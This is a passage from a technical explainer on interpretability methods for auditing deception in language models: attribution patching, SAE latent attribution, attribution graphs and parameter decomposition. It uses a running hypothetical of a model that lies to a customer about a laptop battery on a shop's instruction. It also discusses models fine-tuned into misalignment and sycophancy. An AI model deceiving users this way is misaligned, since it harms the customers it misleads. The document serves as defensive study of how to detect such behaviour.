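Let z be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" when the customer asks whether the battery is new. The gradient of z with respect to a latent is the rate at which z changes when the latent's activity changes slightly. The latent's attribution is

attributionᵢ = fᵢ × ∂z/∂fᵢ

Suppose a latent labelled "deception" has an activity of 5 and a gradient of 0, while an unlabelled latent has an activity of 0.5 and a gradient of 4. Multiplying activity by gradient gives a contribution to the answer of 0 for the deception latent and 2 for the unlabelled one. An auditor who looked only at activity would wrongly pick the deception latent.

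The formula uses zero as the baseline for the latent's activity. To use an honest run as the baseline instead, the auditor replaces fᵢ with the difference in the latent's activity between the two runs. This gives the small-change formula for patching from the previous section.

Unlike a list of active latents, attribution depends on what the later layers compute. In the earlier example, a neuron activates only when the shop's instruction and a question about the battery are both present. When a customer asks about opening hours instead, the neuron is off and no gradient passes through it. The instruction latent is still active, but its attribution through that neuron is 0.

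Attribution takes far less computation than patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activities to test on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching needs a separate run for each one, while attribution covers them all with two forward runs and one backward pass.

However, attribution is only a first-order estimate that treats the rest of the model as linear around the current activation. This works badly for saturated attention. Attention moves information between token positions, using weights that add up to 1. If attention is split between two tokens and the first token's score exceeds the second's by s, the first token's weight is 1/(1 + exp(−s)). At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. If patching a latent lowers s to −6, the weight drops by 0.995, but the gradient predicts a drop of only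 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

Gradient estimates can also miss a latent when its effects along different paths nearly cancel. Suppose a latent raises z by 2 directly but lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total effect is 0.02.

Kramár and colleagues correct for saturation by recomputing the attention weights. To correct for cancellation, they block the gradient at one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. They then patch the components with the highest estimates to remove false alarms. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to bound the size of any effects they missed.

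### Choosing latents by attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used attribution to improve on an earlier method at OpenAI. That method compared a model before and after a fine-tuning that had made it misbehave:

1. Select the latents whose activity differs most between the two models.
2. Steer with each selected latent, and have a language model grade the answers.

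OpenAI's dictionaries typically have two million latents, and steering with all of them would take too much compute, so the method steers only with those that differ most between two models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that these latents need not cause the behaviour. The selection may therefore miss the most important causes. The method also requires the two models to be closely related and only one of them to misbehave.

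Their new method needs a single model. They sample two answers to the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. For each answer, they compute the attribution of every latent at each token of the prompt:

δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss, which is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability. A latent has a high δ if it is more active than usual and makes the answer more likely. The method averages δ over the prompt for each answer, subtracts the good answer's value from the bad answer's, and averages the difference over many pairs.

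Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations at the prompt's tokens are identical. A probe at those tokens could not distinguish the answers, and the difference in attribution comes entirely from the gradient. The method could therefore identify something like the sales-target feature, which is equally active whether or not the model deceives.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on two models. OpenAI had fine-tuned one to give inaccurate health information, and it then misbehaved more broadly. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. They used 35 pairs of answers for one model and 148 for the other. For each model, they steered with the top 100 latents by attribution and the top 100 by activity difference. More of the latents chosen by attribution could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

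The activity ranking compared two models, while the attribution ranking compared two answers from one model, so some of the improvement may come from the better-matched comparison rather than from attribution.

The same latent ranked highest by attribution in both cases. It also had the strongest effect when Dupre la Tour and Mossing used it to steer a well-behaved model, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It activated most strongly on long political arguments and promoted words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", and they named it the "provocative" feature. Neither case was a study of lying, but an auditor who searched for latents labelled "misalignment" would probably have missed it.

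They also distinguish attribution from the gradient alone. A latent with a large gradient could produce an answer if something activated it, but attribution is large only if the latent was also active in the prompt. They therefore recommend using answers that the model sampled. In the laptop case, the auditor should analyse the reply the customer received, not a false reply that someone else wrote.

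### What activates a latent and what it promotes

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE's encoder as its detecting part and its decoder as its generating part. A latent's label usually reflects only what the encoder detects, and researchers have begun to score the two parts separately.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, start by applying the model's output weights directly to a latent's direction, a technique known as the logit lens. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are on this list:

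S_in = (top-activating tokens on the list) / (all top-activating tokens)

For the output score, they strongly raise the latent's activity while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They take whichever token on the list then ranks highest among the model's predictions. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

S_out = P with the intervention − P without it

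Researchers scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, output scores tended to be high and input scores close to zero. Both scores were low in the layers in between. Few latents scored high on both.

A latent for the word "primary", for example, had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had little effect until the steering was so strong that the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write fluently about hair.

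Arad and colleagues report that SAE steering works two to three times better after they remove latents with low output scores, but much of that gain comes from comparing their results with those of an earlier study. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the steering score was 0.191 in the earlier study, 0.293 in their own test without the filter and 0.546 with it. At layer 31, the filter raised their own score only from 0.387 to 0.470.

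*From Input to Output* (2026) gives a further reason for caution about filtering by output score. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, a language model selected latents using descriptions of both their input and output sides. This beat the output-score filter by 30.5% and no filtering by 23.2%, so the output-score filter must have done slightly worse than no filter. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a different measure of a latent's effect on next-token probabilities also selected better latents than the output score did.

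The two sides agree more often when researchers compare meanings instead of exact tokens. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had a language model describe latents from the text that activated them and, separately, from the tokens they promoted. They compared the descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 latents by hand:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of latents |
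|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller meaning | 23% |
| The output description is a broader version of the input description | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One latent in the paper was active on text about business competition and promoted words about war. Together, these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The 41% may be higher than the figure for latents in general, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues included only descriptions that had passed tests of how well they predicted a latent's activity and its effect on the output.

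Both approaches rely on characteristic tokens, which deception does not have. In the laptop case the lie is the word "yes", and a latent that promotes "yes" would score high on output even if it had nothing to do with lying. A latent in the middle layers could score low on output and still cause the lie, if it acts through other latents in later layers. The auditor has to follow the connections between latents to detect this indirect effect.

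### From transcoders to a replacement model

Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately using thousands of neurons. Both add their output to a running sum called the residual stream. The MLPs make it hard to trace connections between SAE latents, because a latent before an MLP affects a latent after it through many neurons at once.

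A transcoder avoids this problem by approximating the whole MLP, so each of its latents is computed from the MLP's input and contributes directly to the approximated output.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, which covers all the MLPs together:

1. At each layer, an encoder reads the residual stream and activates a few latents.
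2. Each latent writes to the predicted MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, with a separate direction for each.
3. The predicted output of a layer is the sum of what the latents at that layer and all earlier layers write to it.
4. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

If f_k holds the activities of the latents at layer k, and W_k→ℓ holds the directions they write to layer ℓ, the prediction for layer ℓ is

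ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ f_1 + W_2→ℓ f_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ f_ℓ

Letting a transcoder's features write to many layers shortens the paths from prompt to output. In one comparison, these paths averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing the original MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. It is still far too low for an auditor to assume that the replacement model would tell the same lie as the original.

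### Attribution graphs

To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for that one prompt. They copy the attention weights from the original model's run, along with the factors that rescale its activations. They also correct each predicted MLP output for the transcoder's error. These steps guarantee that the local model gives exactly the original output, however inaccurate the transcoders are.

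An attribution graph describes the computation in this local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents at each position, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likely output tokens. The edge from a source latent s to a target t is

A(s→t) = f_s × w(s→t)

where f_s is the activity of the source and w is the weight that connects the two in the local model. This is attribution again, with a later latent in place of the final answer. Since attention and scaling are fixed, the connections are linear, and the edges into a latent add up to its total input.

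Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. The completeness score is more lenient and gives credit for partly explained nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Despite its name, the replacement score does not show that the replacement model behaves like the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes it as a measure of how well the transcoder reconstructs MLP outputs, and judges replacement by how closely the two models' predictions match.

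Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The pruning algorithm scales the edges into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, and then multiplies them along each path. If half of the input to "yes" comes from latent B, and 60% of B's input comes from latent A, then A's influence through this path is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Removing the nodes with little influence typically cuts the total number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and the researchers group these by hand.

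When the 18-layer model completed a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, the graph showed two main routes. One led from "plays" and "sport" to latents for sports in general, and the other from Jordan's name to latents for basketball. Suppressing either group in the original model greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had less effect on the other group, as expected if the routes are parallel.

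### What a graph of a lie would have to show

Suppose the auditor builds a graph for the false answer about the battery. These invented numbers show the inputs to a latent that promotes "yes":

| Source | Activity | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for the shop's instruction | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Latent for the sales target | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Latent labelled "deception" | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.4 |

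The deception latent is the most active of the three, but it contributes only 0.1 to a total input of 6. If it doesn't affect the answer through any other path, pruning would probably remove it. It might instead activate latents for a sympathetic tone, which would mean that in this conversation it recognises deception rather than causing it.

The latent counts as a cause only if the graph has strong paths from it to "yes" whose net effect favours that answer. The auditor has to check the signs separately because the influence score may use only the sizes of the edges, in which case a latent that favours "no" can score just as high. The paths should also be weaker in a graph of a matched honest answer, unless the latent is a constant contributor like the sales target.

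The edges into the latent help show what it represents, which patching did not establish. If its input comes mostly from the shop's instruction, it probably represents that instruction. If it combines the stock record with the claim that the battery is new, it is more likely to represent the claim as false.

The latent might still cause the lie even if the graph shows no path from it to "yes". It might direct attention away from the stock record, which a graph with fixed attention weights cannot show. Ameisen and colleagues suspect a similar effect in one of their examples, where the model completed the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had little influence in the graph, and they think it acts mainly through attention. The cause of the lie could also be in the error nodes, especially if they supply much of the input to "yes".

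### Checking the graph against the original model

The replacement model may reach the same answer by a different computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that transcoders have much wider layers than the model they imitate and often different nonlinear units. They can therefore carry out computations that the original architecture could not, and may learn a different internal structure.

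Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders at each layer showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly activating one another. The cross-layer transcoder merged these repeated steps, so its graph did not show them. If the original model does go through these steps, the cross-layer transcoder's graph misrepresents the mechanism.

Bushnaq and colleagues also object that attribution graphs, including their own, show how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them. The earlier neuron computes ReLU(f + k − 1) from the shop's instruction f and the battery question k. A different neuron could compute ReLU(f + k) from the same inputs. When f and k are both 1, a small change in either input changes either neuron by the same amount, so both graphs have two edges of 1. But if the shop removes its instruction,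 the first neuron switches off while the second stays on. The auditor could not tell from the edges whether removing the instruction would stop the lie.

The main reply to both objections is that researchers can test a graph by intervening on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents in the original model and measured the effect on later latents. The graph's influence scores predicted the ranking of these effects fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings.

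Their broader test, which made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, was less encouraging. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over later layers. The replacement model could get the size of an effect badly wrong even when the direction was still roughly right, and larger dictionaries made this worse. A long path through a graph therefore needs more checking than a single edge near the output.

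These interventions also held attention at its original values, so they could not reveal effects that work by changing attention. To find those effects, an auditor has to change the latent and let the model recompute its attention. Some of this work is easier with open tools such as *circuit-tracer*, which builds attribution graphs for models with trained transcoders and lets users set latents to any value.

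Interventions can also recover the missing function, at least when there are few inputs. Four runs, one for each combination of the instruction and the question being on or off, would show that the laptop model lies only when both are present. But each additional input doubles the number of combinations, so a lie that depends on 20 latents has more than a million to test.

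## Decomposing a model's parameters instead of its activations

Parameter decomposition divides a model's own weights into parts and estimates which parts each answer depends on. Transcoders instead replace parts of the model with a substitute that may compute the same answer differently. If parameter decomposition worked on a large model, an auditor could find out which learned computations produced the false claim about the battery, as well as which latents were active.

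### What the parts have to satisfy

A network already comes in pieces, namely neurons, attention heads and layers. Sharkey and colleagues explain why these are poor units for interpretation. Single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to extend over more than one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, set four conditions that better parts should meet:

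- Together, the parts add up to the model's actual weights.
- The output on any one input depends on as few parts as possible.
- An experimenter can remove the remaining parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing that output.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The other conditions are useless without the last one. As Lee Sharkey points out in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a single part that contains the entire network also adds up to the network.

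To study deception, an auditor also needs to know what each part reads from the activations and what it writes back. What a part reads helps indicate whether it recognises deception, but whether it causes deception depends on what it writes and how later layers use that output.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) was the first method of this kind from the same group of researchers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* calls it impractical because it needs too much computation and is sensitive to its settings. The stochastic method (SPD) needed less computation and was more robust, but it was still tested mainly on toy models. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which they applied to a small but complete language model.

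### Splitting a weight matrix

A weight matrix W turns an activation h into a new vector Wh. VPD writes the matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent. Applied to the activation h, it produces (v·h)u, so it reads how far h extends along v and writes that amount of u. It is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its outputs lie along a single direction. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, since a model may use more features than its activations have dimensions.

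A larger mechanism could consist of subcomponents from several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group these subcomponents but seldom used it, because most of them made sense individually.

Training has to find the subcomponents and also learn which of them matter for each token. It repeats these steps:

1. A second network, the causal importance function, takes in the model's activations from all layers. For each subcomponent and token position, it outputs a number g from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent there should not affect the output, and a value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay.
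2. Each subcomponent gets a mask m = g + (1 − g)ρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1.
3. The model runs with each subcomponent multiplied by its mask.
4. The KL divergence between the original output and the masked output counts as an error.

VPD chooses ρ in two ways. For stochastic masks, it draws ρ at random, as in SPD. For adversarial masks, an optimiser adjusts ρ to make the error as large as possible, because random draws seldom find the most damaging combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, they could find masks that removed only supposedly unimportant subcomponents but made the model predict text worse than random guessing.

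The full training objective has five terms, each with its own weight β:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ

The first two are the errors under the two kinds of mask, and the last penalises the size of the remainder. The third keeps the number of important subcomponents low. For N token positions it is

L_importance = (1/N) Σ gᵖ

where the sum covers every subcomponent at every position, and the exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training.

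The fourth term discourages one subcomponent from doing several jobs. Let s be the sum of gᵖ over all positions for one subcomponent. The term adds up, over all subcomponents,

L_frequency = (1/N) Σ s log₂(1 + s)

Suppose a subcomponent helps the model summarise crime stories at 50 positions and lie to customers at 50 others. It contributes 100 × log₂ 101, or about 666, to the sum. Two subcomponents, one for each job, would together contribute 2 × 50 × log₂ 51, or about 567. The importance term is the same either way, so the frequency term favours separating the two jobs.

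### Why removal must work in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues show with a counterexample that removing all the unimportant parts at once and checking that the output stays the same is too weak a test. In the counterexample, each training input gets its own invented component, which makes the network give the right output on that input and has an importance of 1 there and 0 on every other input. One more component, with an importance of 0 on every input, makes the components sum to the original weights.

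This decomposition is only a lookup table of the training data. It adds up to the model, uses one component per input and reproduces every output on that data exactly, but someone could construct it without looking inside the model, and it would fail on new inputs.

Such a table would badly mislead an auditor looking for deception. It would contain one component for each lie in the training set, and each would be important only in a deceptive conversation. The auditor would find hundreds of components that looked like deception mechanisms but had nothing to do with how the model lies.

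The table fails the requirement that unused components can be removed in any combination. If the other components made no difference on the first input, an experimenter could leave any of them in. But leaving in the component for the second input adds a large, unrelated set of weights and ruins the output.

The condition also affects components that cancel each other out. Suppose one component raises the score for "yes" by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both have to count as important.

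The method handles backup routes less well. If two routes in the laptop model can each produce the false answer alone, removing both would stop the lie, so at least one must have an importance of 1. The pressure to keep importances low would then leave the other at 0. If an auditor removed only the route marked as important, the lie would continue.

### Splitting and absorption

The same condition should prevent feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a general latent into many narrow ones. Narrow copies of one mechanism would interfere with each other whenever the masks left several of them in. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving VPD between half and four times the original number of subcomponents. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them at every size, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra latents. When they compared a small transcoder dictionary with one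 eight times as large, 57% of the small one's latents had more than one match in the large one, compared with 2.7% for the smallest and largest versions of VPD.

Absorption is harder to exclude, as the earlier example with r and c shows. There, r is on when deception is present in the text, and c is on only when the model is about to deceive. Of 100 passages, 90 have r alone and 10 have both. Suppose that a weight matrix writes a vector A in response to r and a vector B in response to c, and that the output depends on both vectors. Two different pairs of subcomponents add up to this matrix:

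| Pair of subcomponents | Needed in each of the 90 passages with r alone | Needed in each of the 10 passages with r and c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reads r and writes A; the other reads c and writes B | 1 | 2 | 110 |
| One reads r − c and writes A; the other reads c and writes A + B | 1 | 1 | 100 |

In the second pair, r − c is 0 whenever both features are on, so the first subcomponent contributes nothing and the second produces the whole output. When only r is on, the roles are reversed. The subcomponent with no importance always contributes zero, so no choice of mask for it can change the output. The importance term then favours the mixed pair, in which one subcomponent writes the outputs of both the recogniser and the cause.

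This solution requires r and c to have equal strength whenever they occur together. If their strengths vary, r − c is rarely zero, the output depends on both subcomponents in either pair, and mixing has no advantage. An SAE with an L1 penalty can still gain from mixing even then, so VPD should be less prone to absorption, though not immune to it.

### Two senses of "active"

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a subcomponent can be active on a token. One is its subcomponent activation,

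a = ‖u‖ (v·h)

which measures how strongly it responds to the activation h and how much it writes as a result. The other is its causal importance, g. The two can differ because later parts of the model may suppress or ignore what a subcomponent writes.

The neuron from the laptop example, which switches on only when the shop's instruction and a question about the battery are both present, shows how this happens. Suppose that one subcomponent passes the instruction to the neuron:

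| Customer's question | Activation of the subcomponent | Neuron's output | Output without the subcomponent | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do you open? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the battery new? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The subcomponent, like an SAE latent, responds equally strongly to the instruction in both conversations. Only its causal importance shows that the instruction affected one answer and not the other.

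The distinction between a subcomponent's activation and its causal importance closely matches the one between recognising and causing. If a subcomponent's activation is higher when deception is present, the direction it reads recognises deception. If its causal importance is 1, removing it would change the model's output on that token. A subcomponent that responds strongly to a customer's story about a scam, but has no causal importance for the answer about the battery, would be a recogniser in that conversation.

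Causal importance still does not show whether a subcomponent causes deception. It reflects whether removing the subcomponent would change the model's whole probability distribution over the next token, but not the direction of the change. Suppose that the laptop model gives the lie, "yes", a probability of 80% and "no" 20%. A subcomponent that supports "no" has an importance of 1 if removing it would raise "yes" to 95%, even though it makes the lie less likely. The auditor has to remove the subcomponent and check whether the lie becomes more or less likely.

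The importance function can also be wrong, since it is a trained network that predicts the effect of removals, so its predictions should be checked against actual ablations. It uses the activations at every position, including those after the token in question, which is acceptable for analysing a finished transcript.

### The decomposition of a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a large collection of general text. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were "alive", meaning their average importance was above a very small threshold. At a typical token position, 205 subcomponents, or about 2% of those alive, had an importance above zero.

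They then measured how well the model predicted text with different masks. The last column shows how much of the original training the model had needed to reach the same loss:

| Weights in use | Cross-entropy loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
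| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer. Matching that figure for all the layers at once is encouraging, but the comparison is rough because the models differ so much in size.

Random masks, which leave in the subcomponents assigned zero importance at random strengths, gave better predictions than removing all of those subcomponents. They must therefore collectively do something useful.

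The adversarial tests, which searched for damaging masks, gave less favourable results. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. If these values use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. Masking some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents can therefore move the model's output much further from the original output than assigning equal probabilities would.

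Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but they think requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network may contain many inactive circuits that each add a little positive or negative noise. The noise normally cancels, but an adversary could remove all the negative contributions and keep the positive ones. To discourage this, their evaluation applies the same adversarial choices to a batch of texts, so the search has to find faults that affect many inputs. They suggest judging a decomposition by the ablations people would realistically want to perform.

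An auditor using VPD may be able to show that a subcomponent contributed to a lie just by removing it and seeing the answer change. It is much harder to show that the thousands of subcomponents with zero importance played no part, because some combinations of them can change the output drastically.

Two runs of the method also find different subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random starting values and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read. For whole subcomponents, which have to match on both, it was 0.28. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81, and cross-layer ones reached 0.61. The researchers doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition, so the disagreement need not mean that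 either run is wrong. But two auditors working from different runs could name different subcomponents as the cause of the same lie, and they would have to compare the effects of removing them.

### Comparison with transcoders

For the same number of active parts, VPD predicted text better than transcoders trained in the usual way, and this held under three ways of counting parts. But the comparison was uneven, because VPD is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match the output of each layer.

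Bushnaq and colleagues therefore retrained the transcoders to match the final output as well, and VPD's overall advantage disappeared. They trained some transcoders on the original model's activations and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. They then tested each group under both conditions. The table gives the rise in cross-entropy loss for separate transcoders at each layer:

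| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors included | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD when the test matched their training, but failed badly when it did not. A transcoder that had learned what its layer computes would do well in both tests, so these had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors. This supports the worry that a replacement model can reach the right output by the wrong steps. VPD's results hardly changed between the tests, presumably because its training covers many kinds of partial removal.

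VPD also decomposes attention, which standard transcoder graphs hold fixed. In one attention layer, a pair of subcomponents acting across several heads directed attention to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one of the two, attention to recent tokens fell sharply. An auditor could look for a similar pair that directs attention away from the stock record.

### Six subcomponents or 150

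Many interpretability studies look for a small part of a network that can produce a behaviour on its own. An experiment with the sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows that this can be misleading. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and fitted new importances for this one prediction, to exclude subcomponents involved only in other predictions.

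Without adversarial masks, only six subcomponents remained. Four carried the information from "princess" to "lost" that the subject was female, and two responded to the verb. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, well above the original model's. But they do not fully explain the prediction, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could restore any combination of the other subcomponents.

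When the fitting included adversarial masks, 150 subcomponents remained, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The six subcomponents had been enough to produce "her", but not to suppress the computations that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier work on small subnetworks has the same fault.

An auditor could make this mistake when studying a lie. Six subcomponents that connect the shop's instruction to "yes" might reproduce the false answer with near certainty. But in the full model, the lie might also depend on dozens of subcomponents that stop the stock record from affecting the answer, and those would be more interesting for a study of deception.

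The parts can also help with editing a model. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to ordinary colons. They replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o", and the model then turned emoticons into surprised faces.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared this manual edit with LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable matrix. LoRA with 947 examples beat the manual edit, changing emoticons with less effect on other text. With only ten examples, it did better on the text around emoticons but worse on text in general. They admit that they picked a favourable case, because the model had a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. It may have no such subcomponents for deceptive answers. If one subcomponent served both lying and tact, rewriting it would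 damage both.

### What the answer needs and what the deception needs

A false answer depends on more than deception. In the laptop conversation, removing the subcomponents that produce English grammar would change the answer, so they would all have high causal importance.

Some important subcomponents do even less specific work. In an example where the model predicts a closing bracket, removing one subcomponent from the last attention layer essentially destroyed the prediction. Removing all the layer's other output subcomponents only lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think the first subcomponent mainly keeps activations at their usual size. Honest and deceptive answers would both depend on a subcomponent like that.

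Comparing two closely matched runs can filter out such parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed "princess" to "prince", the fitted importances left 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 from the first sentence, 95 were still there at the same positions, including the ones that responded to the verb. Those that had carried the female attribute were gone. An auditor could compare a lie with a matched honest answer in the same way. These numbers are invented:

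| What the subcomponent does | Activation during the lie | Importance for the lie | Importance for the honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms a grammatical sentence | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Responds to the customer's mention of a scam | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Applies the shop's instruction to the battery | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Passes on the battery's age from the stock record | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Applies the sales target | 3 | 1 | 1 |

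The comparison rules out the subcomponents that handle grammar and the mention of a scam. It correctly picks out the subcomponent that applies the instruction, but that subcomponent may apply any instruction from the shop, including one to be polite. To find out, the auditor would need another run in which the shop tells the model to say something true.

The stock-record subcomponent is active during the lie but has no importance for it. This suggests that the model had the correct information but did not use it, which would be evidence against an innocent mistake. It does not show that the model represented its own answer as false.

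The comparison does not reveal the role of the sales target, since both answers depend on it. The auditor could still test for that role by removing the target from each run. If the lie then became a true answer, while the honest answer stayed true, the sales target would be a cause of the deception. Parameter decomposition could therefore provide better parts to study, but they would still need the same contrasts and interventions as activations.

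VPD is also harder to apply to deception that unfolds over a long conversation, because it estimates importance separately at each token position. Suppose the model settles on a misleading story when it reads the shop's prompt, and states the false claim 200 tokens later. The early and late subcomponents would belong to one plan, but the current grouping method would not connect them, because it only considers which subcomponents are important at the same position.

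A disposition that is always active would be hard to isolate for another reason. A reader on LessWrong asked whether the method depends on each part mattering for only a few tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that it can find parts in nearly constant use, such as the pair that attends to recent tokens. But they accepted that it would have difficulty if one layer had many circuits in use on every token. A model's general willingness to please the customer might be one of many such circuits.

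No one has tested this on a model that deceives. The four-layer model can close brackets and choose pronouns, but it is far too small to deceive strategically.

### Larger models and an independent test

In the LessWrong post, Bushnaq and colleagues described their approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. They are more reserved in their paper, where they list better adversarial masks and a better importance function among the improvements that could help with scaling. The compute required is also a concern. Judging by the layer sizes in the paper, the importance function has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses.

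An independent group has since tried VPD on parts of larger models, with poor results. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared VPD with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), on one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. In one test, a language model was given four passages on which a component was active and one from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. For Gemma, it succeeded 20% of the time with VPD's components, the rate expected from guessing, and 62% of the time with ASPD's. VPD's components were also highly redundant. The tokens on which two components were active had an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

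Cao and colleagues think this happens because VPD learns mainly from changes in the model's final output, a signal that has to pass back through all the later layers. VPD improved when they also trained it to reproduce the matrix's immediate output, but it remained worse than ASPD. VPD's inventors report that it usually needs extensive tuning for each new model, so some of the gap could be due to insufficient tuning. The result is still a serious concern, because on the small model VPD's better-filtered components had done about as well as transcoder latents in this kind of test.

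ASPD is attractive for an auditor because it connects weights to features. Cao and colleagues define the effect of a component c on a feature i as

write effect = (activity of i) − (activity of i with c removed)

and they define a read effect in the opposite direction, as the change in a component's use when an experimenter removes a feature. With these two measurements for every part, an auditor would know which features it responds to and which it produces. But the dictionary for Gemma had 36,864 features and as many components, which makes about 1.4 billion pairs to test. ASPD avoids this by assigning one component to each feature and switching the component on whenever the feature is active.

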